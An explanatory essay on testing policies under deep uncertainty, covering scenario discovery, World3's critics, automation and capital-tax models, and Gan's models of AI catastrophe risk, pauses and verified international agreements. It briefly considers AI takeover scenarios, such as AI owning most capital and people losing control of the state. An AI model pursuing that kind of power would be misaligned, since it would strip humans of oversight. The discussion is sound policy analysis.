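People have used scenario discovery in climate policy and in planning water supplies, among other fields, according to Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery*, an online guide. One well-known case is Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert's *Thinking inside the box* (2010), which tested a proposal to expand renewable energy in the United States. Anyone can repeat part of the analysis with the code in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*. (EMA Workbench is free software for exploratory modelling.)

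The policy was unusually expensive in 89 of the 882 runs (about 10%), and these are the cases of interest. Cutting 10% at a time, PRIM finds a box of 45 runs, all of which are cases of interest. The box therefore has a density of 100%, and its coverage is 51% because it contains 45 of the 89 cases.

The box restricts six assumptions at once, so a policymaker would have to watch six things to know whether the country was heading into that region. She might well prefer a larger box with fewer restrictions, even if some of the futures in it turned out fine. Outside the box, 44 of the 837 runs are expensive, about 5%, so excluding the box would roughly halve the frequency of expensive futures. The next step would be to set aside the 45 runs in the box and use PRIM to search the rest for a second box.

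This kind of testing may not lead to better decisions. Parker and colleagues used behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate the scenarios that the method produces. In 2019, Lempert, who helped develop Robust Decision Making, still listed more extensive evaluation of its effects among the remaining work.

### Revising the lamps

The lamps' box suggests two repairs. The first is to raise a by putting lamps in more kinds of room. If planners could guarantee that at least 85% of infections happened in rooms with lamps, the lamps would fail in only one of the 40 remaining futures. This may be impossible if people catch the virus at home and don't want lamps in their bedrooms.

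The other repair is to reduce the infections that the lamps don't prevent, for example with masks. The number of failures would fall from 20 to 7 if masks prevented 20% of these infections, and to zero if they prevented 40%.

That success depends on people wearing the masks, so the planners need to add mask wearing to their list of uncertainties. Suppose masks prevent 40% of the remaining infections if nearly everyone wears one and 10% if few people do. There are now 200 futures, and the plan fails in 13 of them, all with few people wearing masks and an R of 3 or more. The planners could search again for a measure that still works when people ignore instructions, such as better ventilation.

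The procedure has no rule for when to stop. Each repair costs money and usually adds another assumption, and at some point it is cheaper to accept the remaining failures. To judge when to stop, someone has to estimate how likely those failures are.

### Whether counting runs hides a choice of probabilities

Failing in 20 of 100 runs would mean a 20% chance of failing if every combination of assumptions were equally likely, but nobody has shown that. The count also depends on which futures the analyst included. If the grid ran from R = 2 to R = 4 instead of from 1.5 to 3.5, the same lamps would fail against the same viruses in 34 of 100 futures.

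A critic can say that Robust Decision Making still uses probabilities but hides them in the choice of ranges and the way runs are spread across them. Choosing a range gives everything outside it a weight of zero, and spreading the runs evenly gives everything inside it equal weight. Someone could make the lamps look bad by choosing a high range for R, without having to defend any probability in public.

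Treating the assumptions as independent can also understate the failure rate. A very infectious virus may spread especially well inside homes, where there are no lamps, so a high R and a low a could tend to occur together. If every virus with an R of at least 3 had an a of at most 75%, and the values were otherwise as likely as before, the failure rate would be 37% instead of 20%.

The critic is right about all of this if the analyst presents the count as her result, but she can also report other results from the same runs. The box describes a condition in the world, and it changes much less than the count when the grid changes. When R = 4 is added to the grid, the lamps still usually fail where R is at least 3 and a is at most 75%, and the density of that region rises from 88% to 92%. She can also report that, with a at 80% and e at 90%, the lamps work until R reaches a breaking point of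 about 3.6, whatever range anyone chose.

She can then bring in probabilities at the end and work out a threshold, as with the virus-collecting programme. Suppose an uncontrolled outbreak costs 100 units, preparing masks that prevent 40% of the remaining infections costs 5, and people will wear them. The masks are worth buying if the lamps alone have more than a 5% chance of failing. Let p be the probability that R is at least 3. In the original grid, the lamps fail in 18 of the 40 runs with such an R and in 2 of the other 60, so the chance of failure is

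0.45p + 0.033(1 − p)

This is more than 5% if p is above 4%, so an expert who puts p at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should both buy the masks. The calculation still gives equal weight to the values of a and e. An analyst should vary those weights too, which she can do without running the model again.

People disagree about whether experts should supply such numbers. In their introduction to the 2019 book *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues report that many people think emissions are too uncertain for anyone to derive reliable probabilities for future climates. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, non-experts can make up worse ones. This reply has some merit, because a minister who isn't told how likely a box is will probably form her own impression.

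An analysis can also assign probabilities to only some of its assumptions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each climate-economy model, which requires a probability for each value. It then keeps the different model structures separate, because experts have no strong consensus on how likely each one is to be right. Deciding where to stop averaging is still a judgement, but readers can see it.

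The ranges chosen for the assumptions are the weakest part of this method. It is usually safer to make them too wide than too narrow, because an analyst can later dismiss a failure that requires an implausible value, but she can't learn about a future she never ran. Wide ranges are a problem when choosing the policy with the best worst case, because one far-fetched run can determine the choice. Widening the ranges also won't reveal a cause that the model leaves out.

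### Use in AI governance by 2026

By 2026, people working on AI governance had borrowed ideas from this method more often than they had run it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, cites RAND's guide to Robust Decision Making and a British study that used the method to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes. No published study seems to have taken an AI policy through the whole cycle of thousands of runs, scenario discovery and revision.

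*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives advice close to this method. It looks at forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and recommends using them to structure scenarios instead of planning for a single date. It says governments should ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" and warns against planning around whichever future seems comfortable and probable. But a government could follow this advice with only four or five written scenarios, which can miss a combination of assumptions that breaks the policy, as the single tests did with the lamps.

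Listing the uncertainties in step 1 is harder than getting the software, since EMA Workbench is free and will run any model that an analyst can connect to it. For export controls meant to keep advanced AI chips from a rival country, the uncertainties include how many chips smugglers get through, how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and whether a war over Taiwan stops chip production there. If production stops, the factories might survive or their owners might destroy them. Nobody has decades of data on how these factors affect one another.

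A small part of the question is easier to model. Suppose the controls cut the rival's chips to a fifth of what it would otherwise have, and its supply then stays at that level. The controls delay the rival by the time better algorithms take to make each chip do five times as much.

| Chips needed for a given ability halve every | Delay with no smuggling | Delay if smuggling doubles the rival's supply |
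| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Three years | 7.0 years | 4.0 years |

These numbers are invented, but an official could use a study like this to decide whether to spend the next dollar on catching smugglers or on finding out how fast algorithms improve. She would still have to judge for herself whether a four-year delay counts as a success. The delay may be valuable if the leading country uses those years to make AI safer, but if it uses them to get further ahead, the rival may respond in ways that make everyone less safe. Two analysts could therefore agree on the results of every run and still disagree about whether a given future is a success or a failure.

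## Testing an intervention when the structure of the model changes

In the lamp example, the planners could try every combination of R, a and e without learning that people behave differently once the lamps are on. Suppose people feel safer and meet indoors 50% more often. With R at 2.5, a at 80% and e at 90%, each infected person then infects 1.05 others instead of 0.70, and the outbreak grows. A planner could get the same 1.05 by raising R to 3.75, but she would blame the virus and probably order stronger lamps. If stronger lamps make people feel even safer, people may meet even more often.

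The formula has no term for this reaction, so someone has to think of it before any test can include it. The analyst can then add the missing cause, with a number that removes it when set to zero, and test the intervention with and without it. She can also compare models that different teams built on different assumptions about what causes what.

### World3 and the search for a stable future

Critics did both to *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). The book reported on World3, a computer model of the world that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, academics and civil servants. World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) explains them as vats joined by pipes and valves, where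 the level in one vat can open or close a valve on another.

Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods to invest in building further factories. Limited land, shrinking resources and rising pollution counteract this growth, but only after delays, so population and industry can grow past the level the planet can support.

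The standard run assumes that people keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. Resources run down and industrial growth stops. Population and pollution keep rising for a while, and then more people die because there is less food and medical care. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* explains that "collapse" here means that later generations live much worse than earlier ones, not that humanity dies out.

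The team then tried to prevent the collapse, and the computer magazine *Creative Computing* (1976) described some of the attempts. When they doubled the resources and used recycling to cut demand for new ones to a quarter, pollution caused a collapse. When they added pollution control, food production fell. Doubling farm yields and adding perfectly effective voluntary birth control didn't prevent the collapse either, according to *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Some runs peaked higher before collapsing, but no combination of these technologies delayed the collapse beyond 2100.

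Stopping only population growth or only capital growth was not enough. The stable run required an average of two children per family, no more investment than it takes to replace worn-out capital, a cut of three quarters in resource use and pollution per unit of output, soil protection, more capital for farming, and longer-lasting equipment. Population levelled off at about six billion when these changes began in 1975, but shortages returned before 2100 when they began in 2000.

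### Adding technology that keeps improving

Most of the technologies in those runs were one-off improvements. A hypothetical example shows how much the results depend on this. A mineral reserve would last 100 years at today's rate of use, but use grows with the economy at 4% a year.

| What changes | Years until the mineral runs out |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 |
| Twice the reserve | 55 |
| Four times the reserve | 71 |
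| Use per unit of output falls by 6% a year, starting now | Never |
| The same fall, starting in 10 years | Never |
| The same fall, starting in 20 years | 69 |

If each unit of output needs 6% less of the mineral every year, annual use falls by 2% a year even as output grows, and cumulative use never exceeds half the reserve. An analyst who varied only the size of the reserve would miss this and conclude that growth always exhausts the mineral within a few generations.

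OTA identified the corresponding structural assumption in World3, that technology cannot substitute for resources. Robert Boyd had already changed this assumption in World2, the simpler model by the engineer Jay Forrester from which World3 developed, in a 1972 note in *Science*. Boyd added technology as a quantity that could build up, raise food production, and reduce pollution and resource use. Under a technological optimist's assumptions, the collapse no longer occurred and people reached a high standard of living.

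A group at the University of Sussex did something similar with World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). They could postpone the collapse indefinitely by letting technology improve steadily in the sectors where the MIT team had left out such progress. In the same year, the economist William Nordhaus objected in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data" that Forrester's model had little empirical basis and left out technical progress and the possibility of replacing scarce resources with capital or labour. Changing these assumptions removed the collapse in his version too.

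Economists also pointed out that when a resource such as copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it or find substitutes. World3 has no prices, so it can include this response only indirectly.

Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the population data. Nordhaus had compared real birth rates with only the model's relationship between births and living standards, although crowding, food and pollution also affect births in the model. The *Limits to Growth* team answered the Sussex group that new technology costs money, takes time to spread and has side effects. They later included more technology in their model. *Beyond the Limits* (Meadows, Meadows and Randers, 1992) describes a scenario in which technology advances in agriculture, industry and services, yet the world still collapses without a major change of policy. A version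 of the model from the 2000s has a separate sector for technology that adapts to problems.

The mineral example supports part of each side's argument. Steady improvement can prevent a shortage that no realistic discovery could, but it can fail if it starts ten years later. The improvement also has to continue for a very long time. After 70 years at 6%, a unit of output would need only 1.5% of the mineral it needs today, which is plausible for some uses and impossible for others.

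Cutting resource use, reducing pollution and protecting soil help under both structures, though there is disagreement over whether these measures are enough. The benefit of halting industrial growth depends much more on World3's structure. If technology can keep ahead of scarcity, halting growth makes people poorer without preventing anything, and it may slow the investment that pays for the technology.

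### Comparing the runs with fifty years of data

The data have not yet settled this. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compared figures up to 2019 with four World3 scenarios. The best fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a sharp decline, and one with very extensive use of new technology, which ends in a moderate decline. The stable scenario fitted worst. But all four were fairly close to the data, and for several variables they diverge clearly only after 2020. Branderhorst warns that a few more years of figures could reverse the ranking.

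This also weakens Meadows's argument from the 1970s that World3's numbers were good because the model matched the trends of 1900 to 1970. In the mineral example, the future in which nothing changes and the future in which improvement starts in 20 years are identical for the first 20 years, so nobody can tell from the data for those years which one will follow.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 of World3's parameters to fit eight sets of data. This reduced the average error by 18%, but the model still predicted a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion. Changing the starting values and the weights on the data produced the same pattern.

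That tests the numbers well but hardly tests the structure, because World3's relationships stayed fixed throughout. The fitted values also suggest that something is wrong with those relationships or with the data. The best fit puts the share of working-age people in the labour force at 1.02, which would mean more workers than working-age people. The fit for food and human welfare also became worse than in the standard run. When a program can change only the numbers, the fitted values may be impossible because they make up for a cause missing from the model.

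Nebel and colleagues say that resources and pollution, the two sectors that determine which kind of collapse occurs, are the hardest to compare with data. They also advise against drawing conclusions from the curves after the peak, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. A later essay, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, asks why the predicted slump has not appeared and concludes that the program can give only rough guidelines.

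Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the book, held almost the opposite view from the critics about which parts of the model to trust. EncycloReader quotes her as having relatively great confidence in most of the feedback structure and mixed confidence in the numbers. Hayes studied the model's 150 equations closely and became no more confident in its predictions.

### What rival world models agreed on

By 1982 other teams had built their own models, and OTA compared five global studies. Some of the differences changed which problem people should try to prevent. The World Integrated Model divided the world into ten trading regions. Its reference run led to mass starvation in South Asia, a result that a model averaging the whole world cannot show. In a run where the United States restricted food exports to keep domestic prices down, the starvation came sooner and was more widespread. Researchers in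 Argentina built the Latin American World Model because they refused to accept policies that would hold back poor countries. They asked whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs if it organised production for that purpose.

The models' conclusions about food depended heavily on their structure. All the models OTA compared, except one by the United Nations, predicted that some people would have trouble getting enough food by 2000. The United Nations model lacked the limits that the others included, such as the rising cost of clearing new land and the smaller harvest gained from each extra tonne of fertiliser.

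OTA found broad agreement among the models on a few points. Acting early usually costs less and achieves more. No purely technical package was enough to produce a good outcome in any of the models, and cooperation between countries often served each of them better than competition. Regional food shortages were far more likely than a global collapse. These points held across models with different structures, so they are better supported than the World3 study's recommendation to end industrial growth. The World Integrated Model study instead recommended growth in the regions that needed it.

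The agreement among the five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. OTA based its list of shared conclusions on one by Donella Meadows and two colleagues, so Meadows, who helped build World3, also helped decide which conclusions counted as shared. Three of the five models also had no prices, and all five included little about politics between states.

### Wages when machines can do most tasks, or all of them

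In the economics of automation, a model's structure can determine whether wages rise or fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. They treat work as a set of small tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that machines master more complex tasks as technology advances.

Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation moves faster than companies can build machines. Displaced workers then crowd into the remaining tasks, which makes each worker worth less to an employer.

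A small version of this model shows how the race works. Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Every task is hard to do without, so extra output of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. With machines doing the tasks they can and people doing the rest, output is

Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

and the wage, which is what one more worker would add to output, is ((1 − m)Y/L)². When machines can do everything, people and machines are interchangeable, and output is just K + L. A wage of 1 is what a machine produces when it and a worker can do the same tasks.

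| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 16 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 100% | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 100% | 1,600 | 1.0 | 0.06% |

When automation jumps from 50% to 80% and the number of machines stays the same, the wage falls by more than half. If companies then build four times as many machines, the wage rises well above its starting level, because people are the bottleneck in the last fifth of the work. With an unlimited supply of machines, the wage would be 1/(1 − m)², where m is the automated share of the work. That is 25 at 80% automation and 10,000 at 99%. At 100% the wage is 1, so the change from 99% to 100% matters more than all the earlier ones.

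Korinek and Suh consider two more changes to the model's structure. If AI also speeds up innovation, everyone's productivity may rise quickly enough for workers to gain along with the owners of capital. If growth is limited by a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages fall further.

Employment figures from 2026 are evidence about two of these assumptions, how fast employers hand tasks to AI and whether people who lose those tasks find other work. They can't show whether any tasks will remain for people in the end, because they come from a period in which people still do much of the work. If employment falls among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI while total employment holds steady, that would fit both an economy in which people will always have some tasks to themselves and the early years of one heading for full automation. For the same reason,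 rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

### A tax on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from a prediction by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers and other capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence for the United States that capital and labour complement each other in this way.

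In the table, the same correction happens at 80% automation, where quadrupling the machines raises the workers' share of income from 20% to 50%. It doesn't happen at full automation, where the wage stays at 1 even with a hundred times as many machines, and nearly all income goes to the owners.

Wealth in America is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, it scores 0.75, while income before redistribution scores 0.42. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital paid the same return, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which add nothing to the production of robots, while ownership of company shares has a Gini of over 0.9. Rich investors can also buy into fast-growing private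 companies that are closed to others. If one fortune is twice the size of another and grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%, it will be about twelve times as large after a century.

They conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital, or at least on income from it, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The small model gives a rough test of this proposal under each structure. Suppose a 30% tax on income from machines leaves the economy with a quarter fewer machines, and the government shares the revenue equally among workers who own no machines.

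| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker, without and with the tax | Worker's income without the tax | Worker's income with the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 and 3 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| 80% | 16 and 12 | 6.25 | 6.43 |
| 100% | 16 and 12 | 1.00 | 4.60 |

At 50% automation, the tax slightly hurts the workers it is meant to help, because fewer machines mean lower wages. With full automation, their wage cannot fall below that of a machine, and the payment more than quadruples their income. If owners moved three quarters of the machines abroad, workers would end up with 2.20 at both 80% and full automation. That is still a large gain with full automation, but a loss of nearly two thirds at 80%.

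In an automated economy, owners could more easily move their capital out of a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax in one by making all new investments in the other. At an interest rate of 5%, she would take around a decade to have twice as much capital in the second country as in the first, but at 100% she would take no more than a year. Robots would also not need a skilled local workforce, so she could put them almost anywhere.

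The tax would also slow growth, because growth in this future comes from reinvesting the income from capital. An owner who earns 20% a year and reinvests it all multiplies her capital by about 9,100 in fifty years. With a 30% tax on that income, she earns 14% and multiplies it by about 700. Poor people in a country with the tax might accept slower growth, but after fifty years a country without it would have an economy 13 times as large. This is why Trammell and Patel want international coordination, though they admit that automation would make it even harder to achieve.

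### Objections to the tax

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both of their main claims. He doubts that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax would be the only remedy if it did. He complains that the argument conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, whether investors earn different returns and who really pays a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, similarly complains that people in debates like this leave key assumptions unstated.

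Owners profit only from what their machines earn beyond the cost of replacing them as they wear out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. If a chip earns 35% of its price a year, the owner's profit is 5% of the price. If earnings fell to 30%, perhaps because chips had become more plentiful, the owner would make no profit. Owners could then receive most of the economy's gross income without getting much richer.

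A tax on consumption is the main rival remedy. In a note from January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy where capital alone drives growth. It could reduce inequality in consumption, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating, and they worry that political power would concentrate with it. The disagreement is therefore partly about values, since someone who cares only about living standards may prefer the consumption tax, while someone who fears rule by a few owners has reason to want more people to own capital.

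A reader's comment on the essay raises a structural objection to both taxes. AI systems may understand new kinds of investment so much better than people do that they end up owning most of the capital. A government could still tax them if it had the power to collect, but the reader also expects people to lose control of the state as it comes to rely less on human officials and soldiers. In that case, changing the tax rates would not address the main danger.

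Some of Trammell and Patel's other proposals depend less on the answers. A tax on land and natural resources leaves the amount of land unchanged, so it doesn't lower wages in an economy that still needs workers. But it couldn't raise much, because only about 5% of world income comes from natural resources. Taxing large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than taxing living owners would, since around half of what people leave is money they didn't live to spend. Helping small investors pool their savings could bring their returns closer to those of the rich, whether or not machines ever do all the work.

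### Policies sorted by scenario

*Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2025, collects policy ideas from economists and other researchers and groups them by how much disruption from AI they are meant for. The ideas for nearly all scenarios include training grants, tax incentives for employers to keep and retrain staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for AI infrastructure. Those for moderate scenarios include help for displaced workers and taxes on computing or AI output. Those for the fastest changes include national funds with stakes in AI companies, value-added taxes, and new taxes suited to an economy in which AI earns much of the income.

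A government can use a list like this to see what to prepare for each future, but it also needs to know what each policy would do if it prepared for the wrong future. The last two columns below are inferences from the small wage model, and only the grouping comes from Anthropic's paper.

| Policy | Anthropic's grouping | If some tasks always need people | If machines can do everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
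| Training grants | Nearly all scenarios | Move people into the remaining tasks | Do little, since a machine can do the new job too |
| Help for displaced workers | Moderate change | Supports people between jobs | Turns into permanent support |
| Tax on computing or AI output | Moderate change | Slows automation and the building of machines, so wages could go either way | Raises money from what has become the main source of income |
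| Value-added tax | Fast change | Raises money from everyone's spending | Still raises money, because owners spend too |
| National fund with stakes in AI | Fast change | Pays a modest dividend | Pays a large one |

Training has the strongest place in Anthropic's grouping but does badly if machines can do everything. The paper's phrase "nearly all" leaves room for this, but a government that relied on training would be least prepared for the worst case. The value-added tax does better than its place on the list suggests, because most countries already have one and it can pay for retraining now and direct payments later. But poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the government has to return enough of the money to them.

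The fund's payments grow as workers' share of national income falls. A fund that owns a tenth of a country's capital receives 3% of national income when capital earns 30% of it, and almost 10% when capital earns nearly all of it. The government has to buy the shares before their price reflects full automation, and it could lose money if AI companies do worse than expected. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would reduce that risk, and its managers wouldn't have to guess which companies will own the machines.

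## Testing an intervention when rivals respond: slowing AI development

Owners can weaken a capital tax by moving their machines abroad. If a country slows its AI development, a rival's response can even make the policy harmful when it would otherwise have helped.

In an invented example, one country leads in AI and needs ten more months to build a very powerful system. Its current systems carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and the remaining advances add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard however fast they come, for a total of 0.3. Taking 20 months would raise the total to 0.4, but if the extra safety research cut that by 40%, to 0.24, slowing down would help. If a careless rival's systems also carried a 1% chance each month until the leader finished, slowing down would instead raise the total from 0.4 to 0.44.

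Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a much fuller version of this problem with a leading country and a follower.

### Danger from having AI and danger from improving it

The hazard rate in Gan's model is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

- λ is the chance per month of an AI catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI.
- F is the capability of the best AI. It runs from 0, for AI that can automate the engineering work in AI research, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
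- Ḟ is the speed at which F rises.
- h(F) is the "state hazard", the danger of having AI of that capability in use for a month.
- k(F)·Ḟ is the "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

As in the growth model, making the same progress at half the speed doubles the total state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. So slowing down lowers the risk only if the extra safety research removes more danger than the extra months add. A complete pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard from existing AI continues.

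Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. At full speed, going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40%. Both percentages are the group's judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data.

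Gan uses the 40% to estimate how productive safety research is, by assuming that a 12-month halt at F = 0 would achieve the same reduction. This implies that a year of ordinary safety research cuts all later danger by 64%. The case for pausing depends heavily on this assumption, because the AI Futures Project gave its figure for a different policy. If safety research were half as productive, the same halt would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe. If the research achieved nothing, the halt would raise the chance from 75% to 76%.

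### Treating the rival as a deadline

In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan represents the rival only by a deadline, so no advance may come more than 12 months late. The government also promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling of roughly 1%.

Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Getting it below the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) for safety research, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

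In one plan that can keep them, the lab first does only safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, but later. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety. The plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13% of the total over five years.

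That 8% covers only the leading lab. A real rival may be building dangerous AI of its own during those 12 months.

### How long one country can pause alone

The follower in Gan's later model is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through "diffusion", learning what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

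If the leader halts, the follower slows down because it has less and less left to learn from the leader, so it takes 12 months to catch up even though it was only six months behind. The AI Futures Project also supplied the 12-month figure, and Gan chose the strength of diffusion to match it. With a simpler formula, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

If both countries race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80%. A leader that pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety lowers this to 29%. If the leader instead gives all its compute to customers during the pause, the chance is 71%, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research.

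A longer pause would let the follower overtake. The leader can gain time by making its discoveries harder to learn or steal. If this halved diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months and lower the risk to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, perhaps through chip controls, would allow a pause of about 13 months and lower the risk to 24%. Gan doesn't model what either measure would cost.

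All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches F = 1, for example because it can then defend against the other's AI. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that the follower's AI stays dangerous until it reaches F = 1 too:

| What the leader does | Follower's usual safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 99% | 94% |
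| Pauses for 12 months with safety research | 94% | 47% |

Pausing alone and sharing safety research while racing each barely help here, but pausing and sharing research together halve the risk. An analyst who tested the two measures separately would probably discard both.

### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

A government could also slow its companies without stopping them. Gan tests several such rules against a follower that keeps racing, assuming again that the first country to finish ends the danger:

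| Rule in the leading country | Global chance of catastrophe | Percentage points from the follower's AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 13 |
| Cap on the monthly risk | 97% | 47 |
| Companies must use older AI models for their research | 87% | 36 |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 |
| 0.85% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 64 |

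In a model with only one country, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%, so a regulator who looked only at this model might adopt either.

Both rules slow AI development mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world has two very capable systems instead of one. Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

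But even fixed shares can slow the leader too much. If the leader spends 0.85% of compute on capability research, about the least that keeps it ahead, it takes 47 months to finish. Its own AI then adds only four percentage points of risk, but the follower's AI adds 64.

If there were no foreign rival, domestic companies that coordinated would choose an even smaller share, 0.06%, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. With a rival, that share would let the follower overtake after about 14 months.

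### A verified pause by both countries

If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, hardly better than the 29% the leader can achieve alone. But a joint pause can last longer without anyone losing the lead. After 24 months the chance is 7%, and after 36 months it is 2.3%. (If the leader's success doesn't end the follower's danger, the chance after 24 months is 79%.)

Each country would still like the other to pause while it secretly advances. With the invented payoffs in Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

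Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month. The other country has w months to respond before the programme catches up, and if it restarts in time, both get the racing payoff. Cheating is not worthwhile if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter a cheat.

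Pausing together instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, and monitoring at level m lowers it by 27m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that level of monitoring, w has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

When the pause begins, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement. Growth in compute, which helped the lab that started late, therefore ends this agreement.

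| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
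| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Cheaper monitoring lets the countries afford more of it. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends. Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping the agreement. Gan applies the simulated 32% cut in risk to the example's 10% chance of catastrophe under cooperation. This lowers the chance to 6.8% and reduces the response time needed to 5.4 months.

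Gan warns that the dates depend on the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is much longer than 18.9 months, but the plan's negotiators might also secure cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

"Supportable" is also a fairly weak standard. The minimum monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time, just enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes. Holding a cheat's chance of success to 20% at the start of the pause would take 2.4 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Even within the model, both countries might race simply because each expects the other to.

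Two other assumptions affect the result in opposite directions. Gan treats the follower as winning once it overtakes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still reach F = 1 first after restarting, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would have no reason to cheat. Gan also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security, and including that risk would make agreement harder.

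### Slower progress and lower risk

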